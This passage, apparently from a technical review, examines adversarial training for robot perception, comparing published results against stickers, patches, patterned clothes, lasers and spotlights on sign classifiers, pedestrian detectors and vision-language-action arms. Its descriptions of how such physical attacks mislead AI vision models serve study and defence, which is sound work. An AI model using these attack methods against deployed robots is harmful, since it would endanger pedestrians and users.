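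The example also suggests why a more robust model can be less accurate. The concentrated model uses only one of its three inputs, and in another picture the other two may contain the only evidence of a pedestrian. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on evidence fainter than the budget, but a robot may need such evidence to detect someone in dark clothes at dusk.

Weight decay, an older technique, also keeps weights small. One version adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the term from the score, so its effect fades once the model is confident. For example, subtracting 0.6 from a clean score of 5 would raise the loss only from 0.007 to 0.012. In Goodfellow's digit experiments, adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, while weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too strong for the network to learn properly.

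All of this depends on measuring an attack by its largest change to any one pixel. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that the sign method is the strongest attack on a linear model under that measure, but not the most efficient. An attack that followed the true gradient, changing important pixels more than others, caused nearly the same error rate with less distortion. A developer who chooses a budget therefore also chooses which kind of attacker to prepare for.

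### Accuracy and training cost

Mądry's team tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. With adversarial training, that figure fell to 87.3%, and the network correctly labelled 56.1% of pictures altered by a one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

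These were early results. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) cites a later method that won a 2018 competition. The method's network reached a clean accuracy of 89%, while ordinary training could exceed 96%. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) still described recent progress on standard benchmarks as limited.

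Robust models also need to be larger. When Mądry's team trained small networks against strong attacks, the networks gave the same answer for every picture. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model can fit n training pictures with about n parameters, but needs at least n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each picture. For 50,000 pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, n × d is about 150 million parameters. A small robot's on-board computer may not be able to run a much larger model fast enough for driving.

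Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. Each gradient step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so seven attack steps and one parameter update take roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary update. A shortcut called "free" adversarial training uses the same backward pass to improve both the attack and the parameters, and repeats this several times on each batch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it in *PBCAT* to train object detectors with computation comparable to that of ordinary training. The extra computation happens only during training, so the finished model runs no slower than an ordinary one of the same size.

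### Training against stickers

A sticker makes large changes to a few pixels, so it falls outside a budget that allows only small changes to each pixel. To train against stickers, developers change the set of attacks in the objective. They use a mask to mark the sticker's area, allow large changes inside it and none outside, and search for the worst position and colours.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, did this with a single rectangle covering about 5% of each picture of a road sign. Their program moved a grey rectangle around the picture to find where it raised the loss most, then used projected gradient descent to colour it. They tested the classifier on 40 stop signs with simulated stickers, arranged in the same layout of several small rectangles that Eykholt's team had used. The table gives the share of signs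 that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training | All 16 sign types, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs, strongest sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 100% | 25% |
| Adversarial, small changes everywhere | 96.95% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial, worst rectangle | 92.51% | 100% | 90.5% |

Training on rectangles worked far better than training on small changes, even though the test stickers had a different layout. The test used 40 signs, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points and only large differences are meaningful. Across the full set of signs, training on rectangles raised errors on unaltered pictures from 1.3% to 7.5%. Training with a quicker search for the rectangle's position gave a milder trade-off, with 84% of attacked stop signs and 95.82% of all unaltered signs classified correctly.

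Training on small changes did protect against them. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels, the classifier trained this way labelled 86.8% of signs correctly, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary one. But this training can fail against a different kind of attack, and in a face-recognition test it made the model more vulnerable. With a patch covering 5% of the picture, the ordinary model was right 80.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one only 48.3%.

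Adversarial training may also fail against patches much larger than those used in training. A face-recognition model trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture was right 97.2% of the time when a patch covered 15%, but only 24.2% when it covered 25%. A poster fills more of a robot's picture as the robot approaches, so developers would have to train for the closest view that matters, not just a typical one.

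### Training against patches and patterned clothes

Li and colleagues applied adversarial training to object detectors. Their main tests use attacks that hide people from the detector, with either a patch or a pattern covering the person's clothes. During training, their method places patches at random positions on about half of the objects, keeps the parts of each patch where the gradient is largest, and adds a faint change across the whole picture.

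They trained on everyday photographs of 80 kinds of object and tested the detection of people, assuming the attacker knew everything about the defended model. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there. The patch tests used photographs, and the clothing tests used computer-generated people.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Patch | First clothing pattern | Second clothing pattern |
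|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small changes everywhere | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and small changes | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The combined training protected against patterned clothes, even though it had included none, and lowered the score on unaltered photographs by less than one point. Ten defences of other kinds, many of which clean up the picture or filter the model's internal signals, scored at most 64.4 against the patch and 6.0 against the clothes.

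Surprisingly, training on patches alone did slightly worse than ordinary training, even against patches. Li and colleagues argue that training only on small patches does not prepare a model for attacks that cover a large area, but that does not explain the score against the patch itself. Without the step that chooses which parts of each patch to keep, the combined training scored only 24.9 and 19.5 against the clothes.

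The benefit varied between detectors. On a second detector, FCOS, the combined training scored 58.0 against the patch. Li and colleagues stress that this is 28.1 points better than training on small changes, but it is only 4.1 points better than ordinary training, which scored 53.9. On a third detector, the score rose from 2.4 to 56.3. A robot maker would have to test its own detector rather than rely on a published figure for another.

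The physical evidence is limited to four videos of people in patterned clothes. The defended detector found the people in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no rates. They argue that digital tests are enough because printed attacks usually work less well than digital ones. That is reasonable about the attack's strength, but a moving robot's blurred, low-angle pictures may also weaken the detector.

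### Redesigning the signs

Shua and colleagues let the defender choose the design of a set of road signs as well as the classifier's parameters, again to minimise the worst loss. The program tries alternative symbols for each sign and adjusts their colours, while adversarially training the classifier on simulated pictures of the resulting signs.

The team started from seven sign symbols and designed each sign to resist one of two kinds of attack, either small changes to the whole picture or patches covering about 5% of it. Accuracy under attack was up to 25.18% higher than with the best earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered images also improved. People recognised the signs designed for one kind of attack as well as standard signs, and those designed for the other slightly less well.

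A city is unlikely to replace its road signs for delivery robots, but a hospital could choose distinctive markers for its lifts and restricted doors and train its robots on them. This might make the markers harder to alter without making them harder to copy.

### Errors that training cannot correct

Adversarial training protects best against changes like those in the training set, and developers cannot enlarge that set without limit. When Li's team doubled the width of their training patches, the detector's score fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against the patch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against the first clothing pattern. They suspect that large patches cover too much of the object for the model to learn from it. Attacks of a kind missing from the training set can also work well, as the altered logos of Sitawarin's team did against classifiers trained only on altered signs.

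Training has nothing to correct when a sign is counterfeit, because the model already labels the sign correctly and the loss is low. Labelling counterfeit "pavement closed" boards as false would not help, because identical genuine boards in equally plausible places would have the opposite label, and no choice of parameters can fit both.

Vision-language models need a variation of the objective, because their image encoder outputs a list of numbers instead of a label. If V₀ is the original encoder, developers can train a new encoder V to minimise

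the average over all x of max ‖V(x + δ) − V₀(x)‖², where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The new encoder then gives an attacked picture nearly the same numbers as the original encoder gave the clean one, so the language model doesn't need to change. This should help against faint pixel changes, but not against a printed command, which changes the picture far more than the budget allows. Training the encoder to ignore printed words would bring back the problem with masking, because the robot would also miss genuine notices.

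### Tested and certified robustness

All the robust accuracies above come from tests in which researchers attack a model and count how many of its answers stay correct. A stronger attack can only lower the figure, as it did when Mądry's team increased the attack from one step to twenty. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer.

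For the linear detector, the proof is one line of arithmetic. The score stays above zero when ε‖w‖₁ is less than s, which certifies the original weights for budgets below 0.125 and the concentrated weights for budgets below 0.3. For neural networks, Lechner and colleagues note that the exact check is NP-hard, so in practice it takes far too long for networks of ordinary size.

Randomised smoothing avoids the exact check by having the model label many noisy copies of a picture and taking the most common answer. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each picture. If a robot's computer processed them one at a time, at 10 milliseconds each, a single answer would take 10 seconds, and a robot moving at 4 mph would travel 18 metres in that time. The proof covers only small changes spread over the picture, so it does not guarantee the 62.5% measured against stickers.

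Another method can certify answers against patches. It shows the classifier many small portions of the picture, one at a time, and takes a vote. A patch can affect only the portions it overlaps. Suppose there are 32 portions, a patch can overlap at most 8, and the vote is 25 to 7 for "stop". Even if the patch switches 8 votes, "stop" wins 17 to 15.

The weakness of this voting method is that a small portion of a sign often contains too little information to identify it. In *RED*, Yang (2024) found that the method lowered accuracy on unaltered American signs from 99% to 82%. Yang then gave each type of sign a background of coloured squares, chosen so that almost any portion identifies the sign, and trained the classifier only on unattacked pictures. Accuracy on the new signs was 99% when they were unaltered, 99% under a sticker attack and 95% with patches covering 30% of the picture. Photographs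 of printed signs gave similar results.

These are also tested accuracies, and the baseline looks odd because, with ordinary signs, the voting method did better under the sticker attack (88%) than without an attack (82%). The two figures may come from different pictures, or the attack may not have targeted the voting method. Yang also concedes that the approach needs control over the object's appearance, which rules out pedestrians. For detectors, which a robot needs to find pedestrians, Li and colleagues say certified methods still cover only tiny changes and run slowly.

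### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must address, where appropriate, but it does not require adversarial training or a minimum robust accuracy. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it has one of several listed uses, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, or if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess under listed safety laws. Parcel delivery is not a listed use, and moving among people does not by itself make a robot high-risk, so whether the high-risk rules cover a delivery robot's pedestrian detector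 depends mainly on how product-safety law classifies the robot.

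## What adversarial training did to real robots

Nearly all the accuracies in the last section come from models labelling photographs one at a time. A robot acts on its model's answers many times a minute, so a few points of lost accuracy might be harmless or might make it hit a wall. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested adversarial training on a robot that follows a person and concluded that it did more harm than good. Newer studies of robot arms are much more favourable to it.

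### A robot that follows its operator

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a lidar that measures 541 distances in one flat sweep. Its operator starts and stops it with gestures, which a vision network reads by classifying each camera image as "enable", "disable" or "idle". Once the robot is enabled, a follow network turns each lidar sweep into one of seven commands: stay, or drive forward or backward while going straight, left or right. The robot should stay about a metre from the operator and keep facing them. Nothing else on the robot corrects the two networks, so their mistakes directly affect how it moves.

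The team started with a vision network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and adjusted only its last few layers, using 1,825 pictures of gestures. They trained it on one-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1 or 2 grey levels out of 255. Without this training, a digital change of up to 2 levels per pixel could turn a stop command into a start command.

For the follow network, the team generalised adversarial training into what they call safety-domain training. Instead of protecting a small neighbourhood around each training example, the developer specifies whole regions of possible inputs and the answers allowed in each. The training minimises

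average loss on the examples + λ × average over the regions of the worst loss in each region,

where λ sets the weight of the safety requirement. Here the requirement was that the robot must not drive forward when something is right in front of it. To bound the worst loss, the software passes whole ranges of distances through the network instead of single values. If the bound is low enough, it proves that no lidar sweep in the region can produce a forward command.

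### Three kinds of error

To study the mistakes that adversarial training causes, Lechner and colleagues defined three kinds, using a threshold η for an unacceptable loss.

- A transient error affects a single input. The loss exceeds η there but stays below η for every other input within a small distance. For example, the robot misreads a gesture in one frame.
- A systematic error affects every input, as when a steering model always pulls to the left.
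- A conditional error affects one set of situations. The average loss exceeds η in that set and stays below η elsewhere, as when a robot fails only in narrow corridors.

Software can often correct transient errors by taking a majority vote over several pictures. If a robot takes five pictures before it acts and the errors are independent, a classifier that is wrong 7% of the time will get the majority wrong in only 0.3% of cases. A classifier that is wrong 28% of the time will get the majority wrong in 14% of cases. Voting does not help with a conditional error, because all five pictures come from the same corridor and share the condition that causes the error.

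The team also proved a theorem about safety-domain training. Suppose training stops only when the worst loss in every region is at most δ. The theorem states that the network's expected loss is then at least as high outside the regions as inside them. Inside, no loss can exceed δ. Outside, the expected loss must be at least δ, because the proof assumes that a network does no better on new data than on its training data, and that the training loss is itself at least δ. This last assumption excludes tasks so easy that the network fits them almost perfectly. The regions must also be bounded and must not contradict the labels of the training examples. (Strictly, the stated assumption concerns the total training loss, including the safety term, while the proof needs it for the ordinary part alone.)

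The theorem compares two sets of inputs to the same network, so it does not prove that the network is worse than one with ordinary training. To make that connection, the team also assume that a network's performance on one input does not depend on distant inputs, and that retraining alone creates no new errors. They then argue that new errors should appear near the borders of the protected regions. If the regions are small and scattered across all the data, as in ordinary adversarial training, the errors may be transient or systematic instead.

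### Seven tests at each level of strictness

The team tested the robot in seven standard situations, which differed in lighting, obstacles and the operator's commands. They counted the vision network's misreadings of gestures only when these wrongly switched the robot on or off.

| Budget | Accuracy on attacked training pictures | Accuracy on unaltered validation pictures | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
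| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The robot behaved as well as before with a budget of 1, but with a budget of 2 it made mistakes in all seven situations, including four when it was supposed to stay idle. The team think the even spread of mistakes suggests the errors were transient.

The middle column is just as bad, since 32.5% is about the accuracy of guessing among three gestures. At a budget of 2, the network lost a quarter of its everyday accuracy and gained no useful resistance, likely in part because the team left the early layers, which respond to fine detail, unchanged.

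The follow network had to meet one of three safety requirements, each stricter than the last.

| Level | The robot must not drive forward if | Validation accuracy | Situations handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no requirement) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | three neighbouring front beams read under 20 cm and the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | one front beam reads under 20 cm and the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
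| 3 | one front beam reads under 20 cm and the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At level 1, the robot failed to get around some boxes and along a narrow hallway. At level 2, it also failed to get through a gate. At both levels it failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the forbidden region, which fits the prediction of conditional errors. The network with ordinary training had none of these failures, but a manipulated lidar sweep could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm away.

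Seven situations is a small sample, and levels 1 and 2 differ by only a single gate, but a fall from seven to zero is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear that anyone should build this rule into a network, since a few lines of ordinary code could block every forward command while a front beam reads under 20 cm, with no retraining. None of the seven situations included an attack, so the tests measured how much the training harmed the moving robot's performance but not whether it protected the robot.

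### A second attempt with 456 models

Researchers had meanwhile found several ways to reduce the loss of accuracy. Lechner and colleagues tried them on three robot tasks in a 2022 follow-up, revised in 2023. They used larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of small tiles. They also used adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters as well as the pictures during training. They tested 456 models, apparently counting repeated training runs.

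In the driving task, a network predicted the road's curvature from a car's camera images. The team trained networks with budgets from 0 to 8 on summer and winter recordings, then tested each one in a closed-loop simulator, 100 times in each of four conditions. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. With large budgets, no network drove safely, though the enlarged network and the vision transformer did better than the rest.

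The other 200 runs took place in autumn and at night, conditions the networks had not been trained on. Adversarial training made driving considerably worse in these runs, especially in autumn. This is a serious problem for a delivery robot, which will encounter unfamiliar weather much more often than it encounters an attacker. It also contradicts the hope that training a model to resist attacks will make it more robust in general.

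For the gesture task, the team collected 459 new pictures that resembled the robot's real use. The table gives attacked accuracy on held-out pictures from the original collection, under a multi-step attack with a budget of 8. It gives test accuracy on the new pictures, unaltered, so attacked accuracy can be higher than test accuracy.

| Network | Training | Attacked accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
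| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 1 | 18.9% | 86.1% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 8 | 60.7% | 51.8% |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

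Some of the accuracies measured under attack are misleading. With a budget of 4 or more, the ResNet101 network scored about 44% under attack and 42% on the new pictures. Those are almost exactly the shares of "idle" pictures in the two collections, so the network had probably learned to output "idle" for every picture. Attacks can't change the output of such a network, but an operator can't use it to start the robot.

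The last task used the follow network again. Versions with up to 5.7 million parameters reached 85.2% with ordinary training but at most 78.7% with any safety requirement. Earlier tests on the robot had suggested that the network needed at least 80%.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training still lowers accuracy by an order of magnitude more than the improved methods raise it. At the strictest lidar level, enlarging the network raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while the safety requirement lowered it by 31. At level 2, however, the figures are 2.2 and 6.7, so the loss is only about three times the gain.

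In the gesture task, the best combination, ViT-Large with weight perturbation, does not fit the conclusion. It was more accurate on the new pictures than the same network with ordinary training, and it withstood most attacks. However, it was still 5.2 points less accurate than the best network with ordinary training.

Hardening the network is worth the loss of 5.2 points of accuracy on unattacked pictures only if attacks are common enough. If a share q of all pictures is under attack, the best ordinary network is right in about 94.1(1 − q) + 0.8q per cent of cases and the hardened one in about 88.9(1 − q) + 89.7q per cent. The hardened network is therefore right more often only if q exceeds 5.5%. For ResNet50 trained with a budget of 4, the break-even share is 25%, so the newer methods are a real improvement. Even 5.5% is far too high a threshold for a street where nobody has recorded an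 attack. But an attacker chooses when to strike, so a mistake under attack may do more harm than an ordinary one. If it does 100 times as much, the break-even share falls to about 0.06%, or one picture in 1,700.

### Attacks on the cameras of robot arms

Later work turned to vision-language-action models, which are far larger and have learned from much more data. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attacked four of them through their sensors. Six attacks disturb the camera. Lasers dazzle it or add coloured stripes, a projector adds a false image, and electromagnetic interference adds stripes or splices parts of different frames together. Ultrasound makes the image stabiliser compensate for movement that is not happening, which blurs the picture. Two more attacks drown out the user's spoken command or add another to it.

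The team recorded or modelled the effects of these attacks and reproduced them in Libero, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. Libero's four sets of tasks vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the number of steps. As a defence, the team continued training each model on data, 30% of which contained one of the six camera attacks, chosen at random and applied at random strength.

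The table shows how often the models completed their tasks before and after this training, averaged over the four sets. The figures under attack are also averaged over the six camera attacks at medium strength.

| Model | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
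| π0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

Lu and colleagues report that the training lowered the success rate without an attack by about 3% on average, but the drop calculated from their own figures is only 1.4 percentage points. The largest drop was π0's on long tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%. OpenVLA gained the most from the training because it uses a single camera, while the other three models combine several views and had already withstood most of these attacks. On the object tasks, OpenVLA's success rate under ultrasound blur rose from zero to 66.6%. Even after training, it completed only 16% of tasks when the interference spliced its images.

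These results are good, but the test favoured the defence. It used the same six kinds of attack the models had trained on, and nobody tried to find the strongest version of each.

The team also tested the attacks on a real arm, but only with undefended models, and the results cast doubt on the simulation. In Libero, π0 completed 91% of its tasks under the strongest light projection. On the real arm, which had to pick up and place a block, it succeeded in one of ten attempts under attack and all ten without. The simulated and real results agree for OpenVLA, which failed in both, but not for π0, although Lu and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. A model trained to withstand the simulated attacks may therefore still fail against physical ones.

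### Patches and coloured lamps

Adversarial patches are closer to what a passer-by could put in front of a robot. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, hardened OpenVLA against patches covering about 5% of the picture. They retrained only the image encoder, using the encoder objective from the last section with patches instead of faint pixel changes. An equally weighted second term kept the encoder's output for clean pictures close to the original. Unlike Lu's team, they optimised the patch during training and restarted it from random colours every 1,000 steps so that the encoder would not adapt to just one design.

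The table gives the share of Libero tasks that the arm failed, averaged over the four sets.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| The team's own attack | 100% | 65.8% |
| Older attack on the size of movements | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Older attack on the direction of movements | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The retrained arm still failed most of its tasks under attack, and 91.2% of the long ones under the team's own patch. The result for random noise may be the most useful for everyday work. A patch of noise had nearly doubled the original model's failures, and retraining removed almost all of that effect. Unlike in the autumn driving runs, adversarial training made the robot sturdier against an accidental disturbance. But the noise resembled what the model had trained on, while autumn leaves don't resemble small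 changes to pixels.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that tests in simulation can miss a defence's drawbacks. They aimed a coloured spotlight at the workspace of an arm controlled by SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. In the Libero simulator, the worst light settings cut its success on the object tasks from 89.4% to zero. Training the model on pictures with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness seemed to solve the problem completely, with 93.2% success under the same light.

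The team then tested the models on black-and-white pictures. The original model's success rate fell to 10.0%, but the defended model still succeeded 90.5% of the time because it had learned to ignore colour. Libero's tasks rarely require a robot to tell two objects apart by colour alone, so the benchmark had not shown that the defended model had lost this ability.

A real arm did reveal it. It had to pick the red or the blue ball, as instructed, in 80 trials for each condition.

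| Training | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The model trained with altered hues succeeded only slightly more than half the time in normal light, and 90% of its failures involved the wrong ball. The third version, ChromaGuard, left hue unchanged during training and performed best in both conditions. ChromaGuard helped a larger model, π0.5, much less. That model confused the colours even with ordinary training, and it reached only 51.3% in normal light with ChromaGuard.

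A pavement robot that ignored colour might confuse the red and green figures at a pedestrian crossing. The experiment also casts some doubt on the claims by Lu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues that their training preserved ordinary performance. Their models may still distinguish colours, but both groups measured performance in Libero, where the loss of that ability would hardly show.

Other groups avoid this risk by leaving the model unchanged. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own attention to locate a patch and clean up that part of the picture while the arm is working. This raised the success rate under patch attacks on Libero's object tasks from zero to 70.0%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes checking the camera image against the position sensors in the robot's joints,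 which an image cannot alter. A wheeled robot could similarly compare the movement in its pictures with the turning of its wheels, though that would not expose a misread sign.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. The 2021 robot used a modest network with most of its layers frozen, while the follow-up got its best result from its largest network, with every layer retrained. But ResNet101 did far worse than the smaller ResNet50 at a budget of 4, and OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, was the weakest of the four models Lu's team tested. Extra cameras and the training method seem to matter at least as much as size.

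The studies also differ in what the models learn to resist. Lechner's vision networks trained against an attacker who may change every pixel in the most harmful direction. Lu's and Watanabe's teams drew random examples from a short list of disturbances, which is easier to learn and interferes less with ordinary vision. Both teams call this adversarial training, and Watanabe and colleagues explain that searching for the worst case would take too much computation for models of this kind. Their results show that a large model can learn to tolerate familiar kinds of interference with little loss of ordinary performance. They don't show how full worst-case training would affect such a model, so they do not refute Lechner's results.

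The narrower kind of training is probably better for a robot on a pavement, because passers-by can alter its surroundings but can't directly edit its camera images. The weakness of this training is that developers have to guess which disturbances will occur.

In the 2021 gesture tests, a drop in accuracy from 98.4% to 92.8% had no visible effect on the robot, but a further drop to 71.9% brought nine times as many false commands. Accuracy on images is a poor guide to where such a jump will occur. Task success, the usual measure for robot arms, has a different flaw, since it doesn't distinguish an arm that stops short of the ball from one that swings far off course.

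In simulations by Watanabe and colleagues, training with altered colours raised success on the object tasks under random spotlights from 7.8% to 91.6%. In the runs that still failed, however, the arm strayed up to 56.0 cm from its normal path, compared with 54.7 cm before. The training made failures rarer without reducing how far the arm could stray, and both matter to someone standing beside the robot.

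### Tests that nobody has reported

None of these studies put a hardened model on a robot among pedestrians and showed it an altered sign. Lechner's robot followed one cooperative person, the simulated car drove along a road, and the robot arms worked at tables. Only Watanabe's team attacked a real robot running a hardened model, and they used a lamp. The projects that *Safety in Embodied AI* lists under adversarial training harden single components, such as object detectors and CLIP image encoders, and several of those detectors were meant to cope with fog. The retrained trajectory predictors described earlier were tested on recorded traffic, which could not react to them.

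*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* also finds that real-world evidence on attacks against perception lags behind digital tests. It recommends that studies report whether results carry over to other robots, how long the effects last and how much delay a defence adds.

The most informative experiment on a delivery robot would compare an ordinary detector with a hardened one on the same machine, with and without a printed patch in view, and count collisions, near misses and needless stops. Most trips would have to be without the patch, because the drawbacks of hardening appear on those trips. If hardening doubled the collision rate from one in 1,000 trips to two in 1,000, the researchers would need about 23,000 trips with each detector to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Few groups could do that on a pavement, so most of the trips would have to be in a simulator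 whose pedestrians react to the robot.
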